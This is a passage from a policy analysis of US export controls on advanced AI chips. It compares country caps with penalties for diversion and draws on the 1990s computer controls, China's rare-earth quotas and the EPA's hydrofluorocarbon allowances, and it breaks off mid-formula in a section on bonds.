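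These weaknesses matter more for penalties than for caps, but caps need staff too. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025, taking an average of 62 days each. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had not planned its long-term staffing needs since 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). But when BIS is already reviewing a license application, adding the quantity to a country's total takes little extra work.

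### The computer controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to inspect every sensitive computer it exported to certain countries. In the 1990s it controlled "high-performance computers", a category that began with supercomputers and soon included ordinary business servers. Officials measured their performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, much as they now measure AI chips by TPP.

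From January 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could sell to close allies in tier 1 without a license. For tier 2, which included South Korea and most of Latin America, they needed a license to sell computers above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 contained about 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Sales to these countries needed a license above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, faced a near-total ban.

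These thresholds applied to each machine and did not limit the total, so a civilian buyer in China could order any number of machines each just below 7,000 MTOPS. The system also relied on sellers to judge whether a customer was civilian, and two American companies soon sold computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without licenses.

Officials learned of these sales from a public announcement rather than an inspection. In January 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said that his laboratories had acquired American computers. IBM's Russian subsidiary had supplied Arzamas-16, and Silicon Graphics had supplied Chelyabinsk-70. The IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid a criminal fine of $8.5 million, the maximum for its 17 counts, plus $171,000 in civil penalties. IBM as a whole took in about that much revenue every hour. Silicon Graphics settled in January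 2003, more than six years after its sales, paying a $1 million criminal fine and a $182,000 civil penalty.

Congress responded to such cases in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998. Sellers had to notify the Commerce Department before exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and officials had ten days to object. The department also had to visit each of these computers after shipment. These requirements took effect in February 1998.

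GAO found that in the first year, officials completed the visits for only about a quarter of the computers, and that most of the missing visits were in China. The Chinese government had long refused such inspections. In June 1998 it agreed to allow some, but American officials still needed its consent for each one. GAO also pointed out that a visit could confirm where a computer was but not what people used it for.

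High-performance computers were somewhat easier to find by inspection than AI chips are, because each was a large, identifiable machine. In 1997, officials recovered one that Sun Microsystems had sold through a dealer in Hong Kong. It had gone to a military research institute in Changsha before returning to the United States. A server with eight H100s is smaller, one of thousands of identical units, and easy to take apart.

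The performance thresholds also soon became outdated. By 1999 Apple could advertise its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as a supercomputer that fell under export controls. The government raised the civilian threshold for tier 3 five times in less than three years.

| Announced | Civilian threshold for tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995, effective January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
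| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The final threshold was 27 times the first. From August 2000 it applied to military buyers too. Each delay in raising it meant more paperwork and compulsory visits for machines that had become ordinary. But GAO criticized the government for raising it without adequately studying what foreign militaries could do with the faster computers.

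In December 2000 GAO called the system for controlling computer exports ineffective. The rules measured each computer separately, so a country could buy many machines below the threshold and link them into a cluster far above it. Today's rules partly correct this, because BIS adds up TPP across a data center and across linked sites. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold for data centers could still become outdated.

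The experience is a warning about inspections more than about caps, which the government never tried for these computers. Officials had a legal duty to visit every machine, but they still lacked the staff and the host government's consent. They also learned of the worst sales because a buyer boasted about them, and BIS can't count on buyers to do that.

### Chips that prove where they are

Location verification would reduce the need for visits by letting a chip help prove where it is. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns the result. The signature shows which chip replied, and the time the reply took sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

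maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, but not in mainland China, whose nearest point is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply but cannot make it seem closer, unless someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another machine.

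A slow reply proves little, since ordinary network delays could cause it. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. The system therefore works best if the owner must provide a satisfactory reply regularly, such as once a month, and account for any chip that does not respond. CNAS proposed making this a condition of export licenses and thought chip designers could add the feature through software.

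The main benefit for penalties would be speed. If 400 of a company's 5,000 chips stopped replying, BIS could learn which ones within weeks, perhaps while the company still had money and some of the chips. But it would be hard to tell smuggling from ordinary faults. If a million chips abroad had to reply each month and 0.5 percent failed to do so for innocent reasons, BIS would receive 5,000 false alarms a month, nearly three times the number of end-use checks it does in a year. Owners and sellers would have to resolve most of them, for instance by returning broken chips to the manufacturer.

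Officials need location data less under a cap, because they can count sales without it. But the data would let them count the chips actually in a country and stop a smuggler from reporting diverted chips as broken to make room under the cap for more. Neither system would reveal that a Chinese company was renting a chip that had never left Malaysia.

Industry has reportedly given conflicting answers about whether verification is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the legislation, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that they could do the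 tracking.

Nvidia's actions have since made the industry's objection hard to maintain. On November 30 the company announced that its "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which specialize in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the software can track the location of processors for US government audits. The announcement does not show that the system can resist a determined smuggler, and the requirement does not cover every small reseller.

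### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. It would also require chip companies to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

The bill would let the department choose inspections or company statements instead of location checks over the internet. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories" and gives the department up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that a company expecting a periodic audit can move incriminating equipment beforehand. The word "periodic"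 allows surprise visits but does not require them. If the department chose audits, it would also face the staffing problems of the 1990s unless companies paid independent inspectors.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate had already included it in its version of the annual defense authorization act. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed to include it in the final version, according to Eastland. Both chambers still had to pass that version and the president had to sign it, but Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than half a century.

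### A registry of chips

A chip registry would record the serial number, owner and declared location of each controlled chip, and owners would have to update it after a sale or move. CNAS has proposed a similar duty to notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership, and believes BIS could impose it under its existing powers.

The monthly reports that BIS now requires for American-owned buyers in five countries cover only the sale. With a registry, officials could follow a server from a builder in California to a distributor in Singapore and then to a data center in Thailand. If one of its chips later turned up in Shenzhen, they could start with the last registered owner instead of reconstructing the chain from invoices.

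Prosecutors would also no longer need to prove that a reseller knew a server was going to China, because failing to register the transfer would itself be a violation. The penalty would have to be severe enough to deter smugglers. A smuggler who stood to make $5 million in profit would leave the entry out if the fine for a missing entry were only $10,000.

A registry would give BIS a more accurate count for enforcing caps, because it could add chips that entered a country secondhand and subtract those that lawfully left. BIS could also search for small buyers that share an address or bank account, which could reveal a larger order split among them. The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders gave buyers a reason to split orders this way. The search would work only if the registry recorded addresses and bank accounts and the smugglers had carelessly reused them.

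A registry contains only what owners report, so a dishonest owner can keep listing 5,000 chips after shipping them to China. Location checks or inspections would expose the false entries. Both work much better with a registry, because an inspector needs to know which serial numbers to ask for.

### Rewards for informants

Informants can provide information that trade records and location data cannot, such as who planned a diversion and what they knew. Large schemes involve many potential informants, including sales staff, warehouse workers and freight agents. Suppose that ten people know about a scheme and each has a 3 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26 percent. If a reward doubled each person's chance to 6 percent, the chance of at least one report would rise to 46 percent. The effect is greatest for large schemes, which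 also move the most chips.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that BIS collects with their help. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would have to set up a secure website for tips within 120 days and open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff for lawful reports, and the fines would fund the program.

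The model is a Securities and Exchange Commission program that pays informants the same percentages. CNAS reports that the program has awarded over $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies that the tips led to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. Export cases may produce less, because much of the evidence and many of the offenders are abroad.

Informants would have much more to gain from reporting a large company than a small one. If BIS collected the maximum fine of $240 million on a $120 million order, the reward would be between $24 million and $72 million. If the offender were a shell company with $100,000 left in the bank, the reward would be at most $30,000, hardly enough to risk a career or a prosecution. Since small intermediaries are the hardest offenders to detect, the program would be more useful if BIS could also pay a fixed sum, or a share of the value of seized chips,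 when it cannot collect a fine.

Rewards for informants would help less in enforcing a cap, because BIS can add up export records without them. Informants could still expose buyers who hid their ownership or split an order among front companies to exceed their allowance.

The Senate has passed the bill, but the House still has to pass it. Edwards (2025), in *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Strengthen AI Chip Export Control Enforcement*, reports that Representatives Tom Kean and Julie Johnson introduced a House version in December 2025. Negotiators did not include it among the three chip bills they approved for the defense act in December 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new session begins on January 3. Separately, a spending bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8845* (2026), would let BIS use its funds for "awards of compensation to informers" under the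 export-control law, but it does not include the protections against dismissal or the deadlines for investigating tips.

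## What each approach costs legitimate buyers and sellers

Most buyers of AI chips do not intend to send them to China, but efforts to stop those who do also burden honest buyers. A cap may force them to wait or go without. Penalties do not limit total supply, but they make sellers wary of customers they don't know well. Nobody has measured either effect for AI chips, because the country caps were never enforced and sellers do not publish the orders they turn down. The evidence consists of predictions, a few reported delays, and experience with other goods.

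### The industry's case against the caps

Companies began criticizing the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS published it. Oracle, which rents out computing power, announced plans in 2024 to invest more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia. Ken Glueck, an Oracle vice president, wrote in January 2025 that the draft rule would "shrink the global chip market for U.S. firms by 80 percent" and hand that market to China. Nvidia called the published version a "regulatory morass", according to Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage*.

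Glueck's figure of 80 percent is hard to believe. The rule left sales to the United States and 18 allies almost unrestricted, so American firms could lose 80 percent of the market only if other countries were buying at least that share. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power in its records of large AI clusters was in the United States alone.

In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged the Trump administration to drop the limits on quantity but keep the security standards for data centers. He argued that customers in countries such as Poland and India would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on getting enough American chips. The position also suited Microsoft's business, because the company could meet strict security standards more easily than a small competitor could.

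Two think tanks made the same argument about foreign suppliers in more detail. In *Export Controls on AI Chips*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation pointed out that data centers gain power by linking many processors, so a buyer refused Nvidia's chips could link a larger number of weaker ones from a Chinese designer such as Biren. In *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), Brookings expected Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates to invest in supply chains outside American jurisdiction. Both think tanks feared that American chip companies would lose revenue they needed to develop their next products.

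The main reply to the concern that caps push buyers toward Chinese chips is that Chinese companies had few to sell. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. The allocations of five capped countries alone add up to more than 200,000 chips. But this reply weakens as Chinese production grows. Buyers who switch chips also have to change software, so they may not return after the United States lifts a cap.

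American sellers might also have lost less than they feared because chips were scarce. When Nvidia can sell every advanced chip TSMC makes for it, a chip it cannot ship to Brazil can go to a customer in Texas. A cap then changes who gets the chips without reducing the seller's income much. It costs the seller more once production catches up with demand.

ITIF preferred to control only the largest clusters, those with 100,000 to 400,000 chips, which are few and sometimes visible from satellites. This would have spared nearly all honest buyers and suited BIS's aim of keeping the biggest training sites in trusted countries, but it would have done little about smugglers who move servers in small batches.

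### How many countries would have reached their cap

Defenders of the caps answered most of these complaints by arguing that few countries would have needed more chips than they were allowed. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that 50,000 H100-equivalents would cover much of the commercial use in most countries, since most data centers contain far fewer chips. It named India as a country likely to reach the limit quickly but did not estimate how many others would.

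In the same month, Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced a first order of 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At about 54,000 TPP each, the chips total about 972 million TPP, 23 percent more than Saudi Arabia's entire three-year allocation. Reuters reported that month that the United Arab Emirates might import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Malaysia would probably have reached its limit too, given how many data centers companies were building there.

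Probably only a few countries would therefore have reached their caps, perhaps a dozen or fewer out of roughly 120, although nobody seems to have published a country-by-country forecast. But those few countries accounted for much of the demand. If 110 countries wanted 5,000 chips each and ten wanted 300,000 each, a cap of 50,000 per country would leave 92 percent of the countries unaffected but block sales of 2.5 million of the 3.55 million chips wanted, or about 70 percent.

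Some of those buyers could have avoided the cap by becoming validated end users. Humain might have done so if the Saudi and American governments had reached an agreement. The defenders' reply therefore holds for most countries, but not for the countries where most of the chips would have gone, unless BIS had approved large buyers quickly.

The Carnegie Endowment proposed changes to make the caps less burdensome. It would have given India a larger allocation and let trusted cloud companies decide how to divide their foreign chips among countries, within an overall limit. It also proposed cutting the exemption for small orders from 1,700 H100-equivalents to about 300, then doubling it each year for three years. Small buyers would have faced more licensing at first, but by the fourth year the exemption would have been 2,400, higher than the original.

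### Waiting, rationing and planning

A cap also creates uncertainty for buyers who eventually get their chips. ITIF asked what would happen if a country had room for 25,000 chips and three companies each applied to ship 10,000. Under the final rule's running count, the third company would have received at most 5,000. That settles the allocation, but a seller negotiating a contract would still not have known how much room its competitors had left it.

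The problem is worse for an investor in a data center that takes two years to build. An investor who started in 2025 would have wanted a promise of chips for 2027. The conditions that kept speculators from hoarding allowances, such as one-year licenses, would also have kept the investor from reserving a share that early. The investor would have had to build the data center first and hope the country still had room under its limit.

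Licensing can be slow even without a cap. Carnegie Endowment recounts that the Biden administration took months to help broker a deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, while both waited for licenses. As a rough example of what such delays cost, suppose a data center plans to rent out 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each. If it waits 62 days, the average time BIS took to process an application in 2025, it forgoes almost $30 million in rent. It will earn some of this later, but by then newer chips may have pushed down the price it can charge.

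Biden administration officials argued that the AI Diffusion Rule would shorten licensing waits for most buyers. According to Breaking Defense, one told reporters that it removed "fairly long delays in licensing" for small quantities. That was true in the Gulf and Central Asia, where even small orders had needed a license since 2023. Buyers in India and Brazil had not needed licenses before the rule, so its exemption for small orders only preserved part of the license-free access they already had.

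Brookings worried most about the companies that would benefit from the limits. It expected a handful of approved American cloud providers to gain privileged access and then lobby to keep it. The percentages in the rule give this concern some support. A company that placed 7 percent of its computing power in each of three middle-group countries would have had only 4 percent left for all the others, or 40,000 chips for a company with a million H100s. Customers in a small country might then have found no approved provider nearby, though they could still have bought chips themselves through the exemption for small orders or an ordinary license.

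Brookings also pointed out that the same chips have uses besides AI, such as graphics and analyzing large data sets. A cap in TPP limits all these uses equally, because BIS counts the chips' processing performance regardless of how the buyer uses them.

### Complaints from governments in the middle group

The Carnegie Endowment reports that India and Israel objected to being left out of the most trusted group. Ten European Union member states were in the group and 17, including Poland and Portugal, were not. The European Commission complained that this division made little sense because goods move freely among member states and the United States had an interest in selling to all of them.

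Many of these governments objected more to their rank than to the limit on supply. Portugal might never have used 50,000 H100s, but an investor choosing between Lisbon and Madrid would have noticed that only Portugal had a limit. BIS could reply that it had chosen the trusted governments for their record on preventing diversion, and that others could double their allocation by signing an agreement. But the rule included no procedure for moving a country into the trusted group. The Carnegie Endowment wanted the US government to state explicitly that countries could join, and to admit the whole European Union at once.

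ITIF predicted that countries forced to choose between the United States and China would often choose China. That prediction may overstate how much a cap would change a government's foreign policy, but a government given a low rank could still be less willing to help with the investigations that penalties depend on.

### China's rare-earth quotas

China's export quotas on rare earths provide measured evidence of how a tight limit affects foreign buyers. Rare earths are 17 metals used in products such as magnets, lasers and catalysts, and China mined about 97 percent of the world's supply in 2010. It had limited exports for years, but in 2010 it cut the annual quota from about 50,000 tonnes to about 30,000. The quota for the second half of that year was 72 percent lower than in the second half of 2009. The annual quota then stayed near 30,000 tonnes until 2014.

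Prices outside China rose sharply. Foreign buyers paid less than $5 a kilogram for cerium oxide, used to polish glass, in 2009 and well over $100 by the middle of 2011, several times the price inside China. Cheap metals had the largest percentage increases because China set the quota by weight. A kilogram of cerium used up as much of an exporter's quota as a kilogram of the much more valuable dysprosium, so exporters would sell cerium abroad only at a very large markup.

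A cap measured in TPP would have a milder version of this effect. If a country were close to its cap, sellers would use the remaining allowance on whichever chips earned the most profit per unit of TPP. Buyers who wanted cheaper or older models might be unable to get them.

Rare-earth smuggling from China was extensive. According to a 2012 Chinese government white paper, foreign customs recorded 35 percent more rare-earth imports from China than Chinese customs recorded as exports in 2006, and 120 percent more in 2011. Chinese customs counted roughly 17,000 tonnes of exports in 2011, which suggests that smugglers moved about 20,000 tonnes, more than was exported legally.

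The quota was probably not the only cause of the smuggling. Legal exporters as a group used little more than half of it in 2011. Smugglers also avoided export taxes and sold ore from mines that exceeded China's production limits. The smuggling figure is therefore better evidence that a price gap attracts evasion than of how much evasion a quota causes.

Foreign competitors responded, but slowly. The American company Molycorp reopened a rare earth mine in California, and the Australian company Lynas began processing ore in Malaysia with financial help from Japan. Buyers also found ways to use less rare earth material. China still accounted for around 85 percent of mining in 2014, and Molycorp filed for bankruptcy the following year after prices fell. If chips followed the same pattern, ITIF and Brookings would be right that a cap encourages competitors to enter the market, but those competitors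 might need years and government money to become established, since advanced chips are at least as hard to make as rare earths are to mine and process.

The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged the quotas at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2012. China defended them as a way to conserve a limited resource. In March 2014 a WTO panel ruled against China, finding that the quotas served its industrial policy and placed no comparable limits on Chinese users. The WTO's Appellate Body upheld the main findings in August, and China abolished the quotas at the start of 2015.

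China's quotas on rare earth exports relied on a price difference. Cheaper rare earths at home helped Chinese manufacturers and encouraged foreign ones to move to China, and exempting foreign manufacturers would have removed that advantage. A cap on chip exports is meant to protect security, and the United States is no safer when a Brazilian hospital pays more for chips. It can therefore exempt such buyers, allow sales to those that accept inspection, or raise the cap without defeating the cap's purpose.

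Security policy and industrial policy can look alike to a foreign buyer. The AI Diffusion Rule, which required American cloud companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States, served both. WTO rules have an exception for essential security interests, so they treat the two differently. China began a WTO dispute over American chip controls in 2022, but no ruling has settled whether the exception covers them.

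### Customers that sellers turn away

Penalties for diversion affect honest buyers by making suppliers more cautious. A server builder that fears a fine will investigate new customers, and the cost of an investigation depends only partly on the size of the order. Suppose an investigation costs $50,000 and the builder keeps 10 percent of the sale price. The builder earns $3 million on a $30 million order, which easily covers the investigation, but only $30,000 on a single $300,000 server, which does not. Unless it expects repeat orders or can charge for the investigation, the builder will refuse even honest new customers whose orders are worth less than $500,000.

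Penalties after diversion can lead to over-compliance, in which a company refuses lawful business because checking it costs too much or a mistake would be too expensive. The closest measured parallel is in banking. After regulators imposed large fines for money laundering and sanctions breaches, many banks stopped handling international payments for banks in small or poor countries. The number of active correspondent banks, which provide this service, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Low profits also contributed, so the fall suggests how large the effect of fines might be but doesn't prove that they caused it.

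The Remote Access Rule increases the work that sellers have to do. Although it requires licenses in advance, a seller decides whether it needs one, and it faces a penalty if it decides wrongly. National Law Review describes the main tasks for those who supply a foreign data center without a license:

- They must collect and keep records of how the data center screens its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them.
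- They must tell the recipient that it needs approval from BIS if it later starts providing restricted companies with more computing power than the rule allows.

They should also watch for such changes after delivery, because a check at the time of sale may soon be out of date.

BIS had given narrower guidance in May 2025, when it told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. Ten megawatts can power and cool roughly 7,000 H100s. Under the new threshold, a data center about a tenth of that size could need a license if it rented all its chips to Chinese companies, so sellers have to question many more operators.

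Clear instructions can reduce these costs. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that the agency added its procedures for foundries in response to requests from the public. Companies evidently saw some value in knowing which checks would satisfy officials. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reports that the Commerce Department has since emphasized enforcement more and engaged less with industry. This encourages over-compliance, because companies face a greater risk of punishment and get less help avoiding it.

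### When a data center withholds its customer list

The Remote Access Rule's presumption of knowledge applies when a data center cannot or will not describe its customers. This is particularly hard on operators with lawful reasons for secrecy. An operator may have promised its customers confidentiality, be restricted by privacy law, serve its own country's defense ministry, or buy from a supplier that has invested in its competitors. It can also be difficult for an operator to find out who owns its customers. For example, a customer in Singapore may belong to an investment fund that does not name its investors, and the data center cannot force it to.

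BIS has a good reason for the presumption, though. Without it, an operator that rented chips to a forbidden customer could protect its supplier by refusing to answer questions, and the supplier would have little reason to insist on answers. An independent auditor might solve part of the problem by examining the customer list and certifying, without revealing any names, how much computing power restricted companies use, but only if BIS accepted the certificate.

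The burden on buyers will vary with their bargaining power. A large operator can afford lawyers and auditors, and its supplier will work hard to keep its business. A supplier may refuse to sell to a small operator that cannot provide the same evidence, even if none of the operator's customers is Chinese. The operator is unlikely to learn whether the supplier suspected something specific or simply wanted to avoid the trouble.

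### The dispute over earlier rentals

Penalties cost companies more when they cannot tell what the law requires, as in the dispute over whether the 2023 license requirement already covered some rentals. BIS now maintains, as quoted by Holland & Knight, that the requirement "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments to Chinese companies. On this reading, some sellers broke the law by supplying data centers abroad that mainly served one Chinese company.

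BIS issued its earlier advice in those sellers' favor in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes from this history that US export controls did not bar such rentals before the new rule. Morrison Foerster adds that abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 left companies unsure whether the parts that restated older guidance still applied.

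BIS can answer that the old opinions were about the service a data center provides to its customer, while its new reading of the 2023 rule is about the earlier shipment of chips to the data center. A seller might therefore have needed a license to send chips to Malaysia for a Chinese company's use, even though the rules didn't cover the rental.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes its new rule in ways that fit this argument less well. It calls the new control on data centers "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing controls did not reach that far. Its announcement also spoke of "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments (BIS, 2026). These phrases are only modest evidence against BIS, because both could refer to the new threshold rather than the older requirement.

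American courts can overturn a penalty if an agency did not give fair notice of what its rules prohibited. In 2019 a federal court in Texas threw out a $2 million Treasury fine against ExxonMobil for this reason. The company had signed contracts with a Russian oil company, whose chief executive also signed them while personally under sanctions. A seller accused over earlier shipments could make a similar argument.

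The uncertainty also makes voluntary disclosure less attractive. Suppose a seller shipped $100 million worth of servers to a data center in 2024, knowing that a Chinese company would rent most of them. The maximum civil fine is $200 million. If the seller can halve the fine by disclosing the shipment and giving up its legal defense, it pays $100 million. If it stays silent, it might estimate a 60 percent chance that BIS finds out and a 50 percent chance that BIS then wins in court, for an expected fine of $60 million. BIS would get more disclosures if it promised small fines, or none, for shipments made before it announced its new reading.

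WilmerHale notes that the new rule also binds data center operators, so operators as well as sellers face legal risk. An operator that ends a Chinese customer's contract to avoid trouble under American law may have to compensate that customer under local law.

### Who bears each cost

Caps and penalties burden different buyers. A country cap falls hardest on large or late buyers in the few countries that reach it, while small buyers may not notice it, particularly if they are exempt. Penalties lead sellers to screen buyers, which weighs most on small and unfamiliar buyers in every country, because a seller can spread the cost of an investigation over a large order.

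| Cost | Who mainly bears it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chips refused under a full cap | Late or fast-growing buyers in large markets | No measurement, since the caps never applied |
| Higher local prices under a cap | Buyers without an allowance | Rare-earth prices; none for AI chips |
| Sales lost to foreign suppliers | US chip designers and cloud companies | Forecasts, some by companies with an interest |
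| Customer screening | Sellers, then small or new buyers | No published total for AI chips |
| Unclear past duties | Sellers and data centers with Chinese customers | Legal analyses, but no court ruling |

If a cap made 50,000 chips in a country $6,000 more expensive each, buyers would pay an extra $300 million to the companies that held the allowances. Lost sales are different because when a hospital never gets its chips, or a laboratory's supplier won't reply, nobody else gains what they lose. A government could recover some of the $300 million by auctioning the allowances, but an auction would not make more chips available.

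Licensing can accompany either approach, so its costs fall outside this comparison. Holland & Knight warns that the November rule will immediately disrupt chip designers based in Israel unless BIS has already approved them, because they cannot qualify for the easier "authorized" status. Israel escaped the country cap it had complained about, but its designers now face a new obstacle to getting their chips made.

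BIS could measure part of the burden at little expense. For the five countries that now need licenses, it could publish how many local companies apply, how long they wait and how many withdraw, and compare their imports with those of the exempt American companies. These figures would not include buyers whom sellers turned away before anyone applied for a license. Finding them would require a survey that asks universities and small data centers which suppliers refused their orders and what reasons they gave.

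## Designs that combine a cap with penalties

A fixed cap restricts a careful buyer as much as a smuggler, and a fine does little to deter a company with no money. Governments could address both problems by basing the number of chips a buyer may receive next on what happened to its earlier ones.

### An allowance that depends on the buyer's record

In the simplest version, each buyer has a yearly allowance that grows when inspectors find its chips in place and shrinks when they do not. No government appears to have tried this for AI chips, so the rule and all the numbers in this example are invented:

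next year's allowance = this year's allowance + 0.5 × new chips found − 10 × chips missing

Suppose a data-center company in Malaysia is allowed to buy 1,000 H100s in its first year, and it buys its full allowance every year. Inspectors visit at the end of each year, and in the second year they cannot account for 100 chips.

| Year | Allowance | New chips found | Missing | Next year's allowance |
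|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 100 | 1,500 + 700 − 1,000 = 1,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 + 600 = 1,800 |

With a clean record, the company could have bought 2,250 chips in year 3 and 3,375 in year 4. The 100 missing chips therefore reduced its allowance by 2,625 chips over those two years. If it earns $3,000 from each chip it uses lawfully, it loses about $7.9 million. If it gains $20,000 more by diverting a chip than by using it, it gains $2 million by diverting 100 chips. Diversion is then unprofitable if the chance that inspectors notice exceeds about 25 percent.

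BIS would not have to prove who moved the chips or what they knew, the hardest steps in a prosecution. The limit would also loosen for honest buyers instead of holding them back for years.

The threat deters only buyers that plan to stay in business. A patient smuggler could keep a clean record for three years, collect 4,750 chips and then send them all to China. At $20,000 each, the smuggler would make an extra $95 million, compared with about $10 million in lawful profit from the fourth year's allowance. Slower growth in the allowance would reduce the temptation, but it would also hold back honest companies.

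CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 chips from a reseller, set them up in a nearby data center so that inspectors would see them, and only then sent them to China. Under the invented rule, passing that inspection would have earned the shell company a larger allowance.

A company that loses its allowance can also start again under a new name, so every new buyer, honest or not, would have to begin with a small allowance. Ordinary record-keeping errors would also be penalized, since with these numbers a buyer that cannot account for about 5 percent of its new chips gets no increase. Buyers would therefore need an accepted way to report broken chips, such as returning them to the manufacturer. Yearly visits to 500 buyers would equal more than a quarter of the 1,840 end-use checks that BIS completed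 in fiscal 2025.

### The hydrofluorocarbon allowances

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already runs a system of this kind for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), climate-warming gases used mainly for cooling. A 2020 law requires the agency to cut their production and consumption to 15 percent of the baseline by 2036. A company must spend allowances on every kilogram it produces or imports, according to EPA's *HFC Allowances*. The agency weights each gas by its effect on the climate, much as BIS weights chips by their computing power. The Federal Register's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2025) puts the 2026 cap on consumption at about 181.5 million weighted tonnes.

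EPA's *Administrative Consequences Under the HFC Allocation Rule* describes three ways to reduce a company's allowances:

- The agency can withhold allowances until the company complies, for example by filing a missing audit.
- It can retire them, so that they expire unused.
- It can revoke them and share them among other companies.

Wilhelmsen Ships Service, for example, imported HFCs without enough allowances. The agency retired 1,487 tonnes of the company's 2026 allowances and revoked another 743 as the 50 percent premium for a first offense. The company lost about 9 percent of its allocation for the year.

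If a penalty exceeds a year's allocation, the agency takes the rest from later years. It can also spread a large penalty over several years. Honeywell is losing 4.6 million tonnes between 2024 and 2028, with the largest deductions at the end. The deduction for 2026 was less than 2 percent of that year's allocation, so this sanction can be mild for a large company.

The agency can act quickly because it does not need a court's permission and because the law treats an allowance as a limited permission instead of property. It gives at least 30 days' notice, according to J. J. Keller, and freezes the allowances in the meantime. The company has 14 days to object.

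Withholding allowances seems to be an easy way to get companies to file their reports. Solvay Fluorides recovered 139,000 tonnes of allowances about a month after the agency withheld them over a missing audit. Revoking allowances gives competitors a small financial reason to report violations, because the revoked allowances go to other companies.

Companies may falsify or misstate the records that determine their allocation. The agency retired about 4.9 million tonnes of Altair Partners' allowances for 2022 and 2023 over misreported data. It also ordered allowances withheld from three other companies, but they had none for 2026, so the penalty had no effect.

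The same problem arises with smugglers who never apply for allowances. The agency needs fines and border checks to deal with them, and CustomsMobile's *Administrative consequences* shows that the regulation leaves those powers intact. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that the agency fined three importers between about $248,000 and $382,000 for failing to report their imports. In fiscal 2022, a federal task force stopped illegal HFC imports equivalent to more than 889,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

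In October 2026 the agency issued HFC allowances for 2027, again with deductions for violations. The scheme is good evidence that an American agency can adjust hundreds of allowances without constant litigation over each one, but weaker evidence that BIS could find missing chips. Illegal shipments of HFCs arrive at American ports, where officials can compare the cargo with the importer's allowances, but BIS has no such checkpoint when chips are diverted abroad.

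### Bonds paid before shipment

Before shipment, a buyer could post a bond, which it would recover if the chips stayed with their authorized user. Alternatively, a bank could hold the money in escrow. Either arrangement would help against companies set up for a single deal. Such companies may not care about losing next year's allowance, but they could still lose the deposit, and BIS would not have to find their assets afterwards.

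The size of the bond depends on how likely a smuggler is to lose it. If diverting a chip brings in an extra $20,000, the bond for each chip has to exceed

$20,000 / chance of forfeiture

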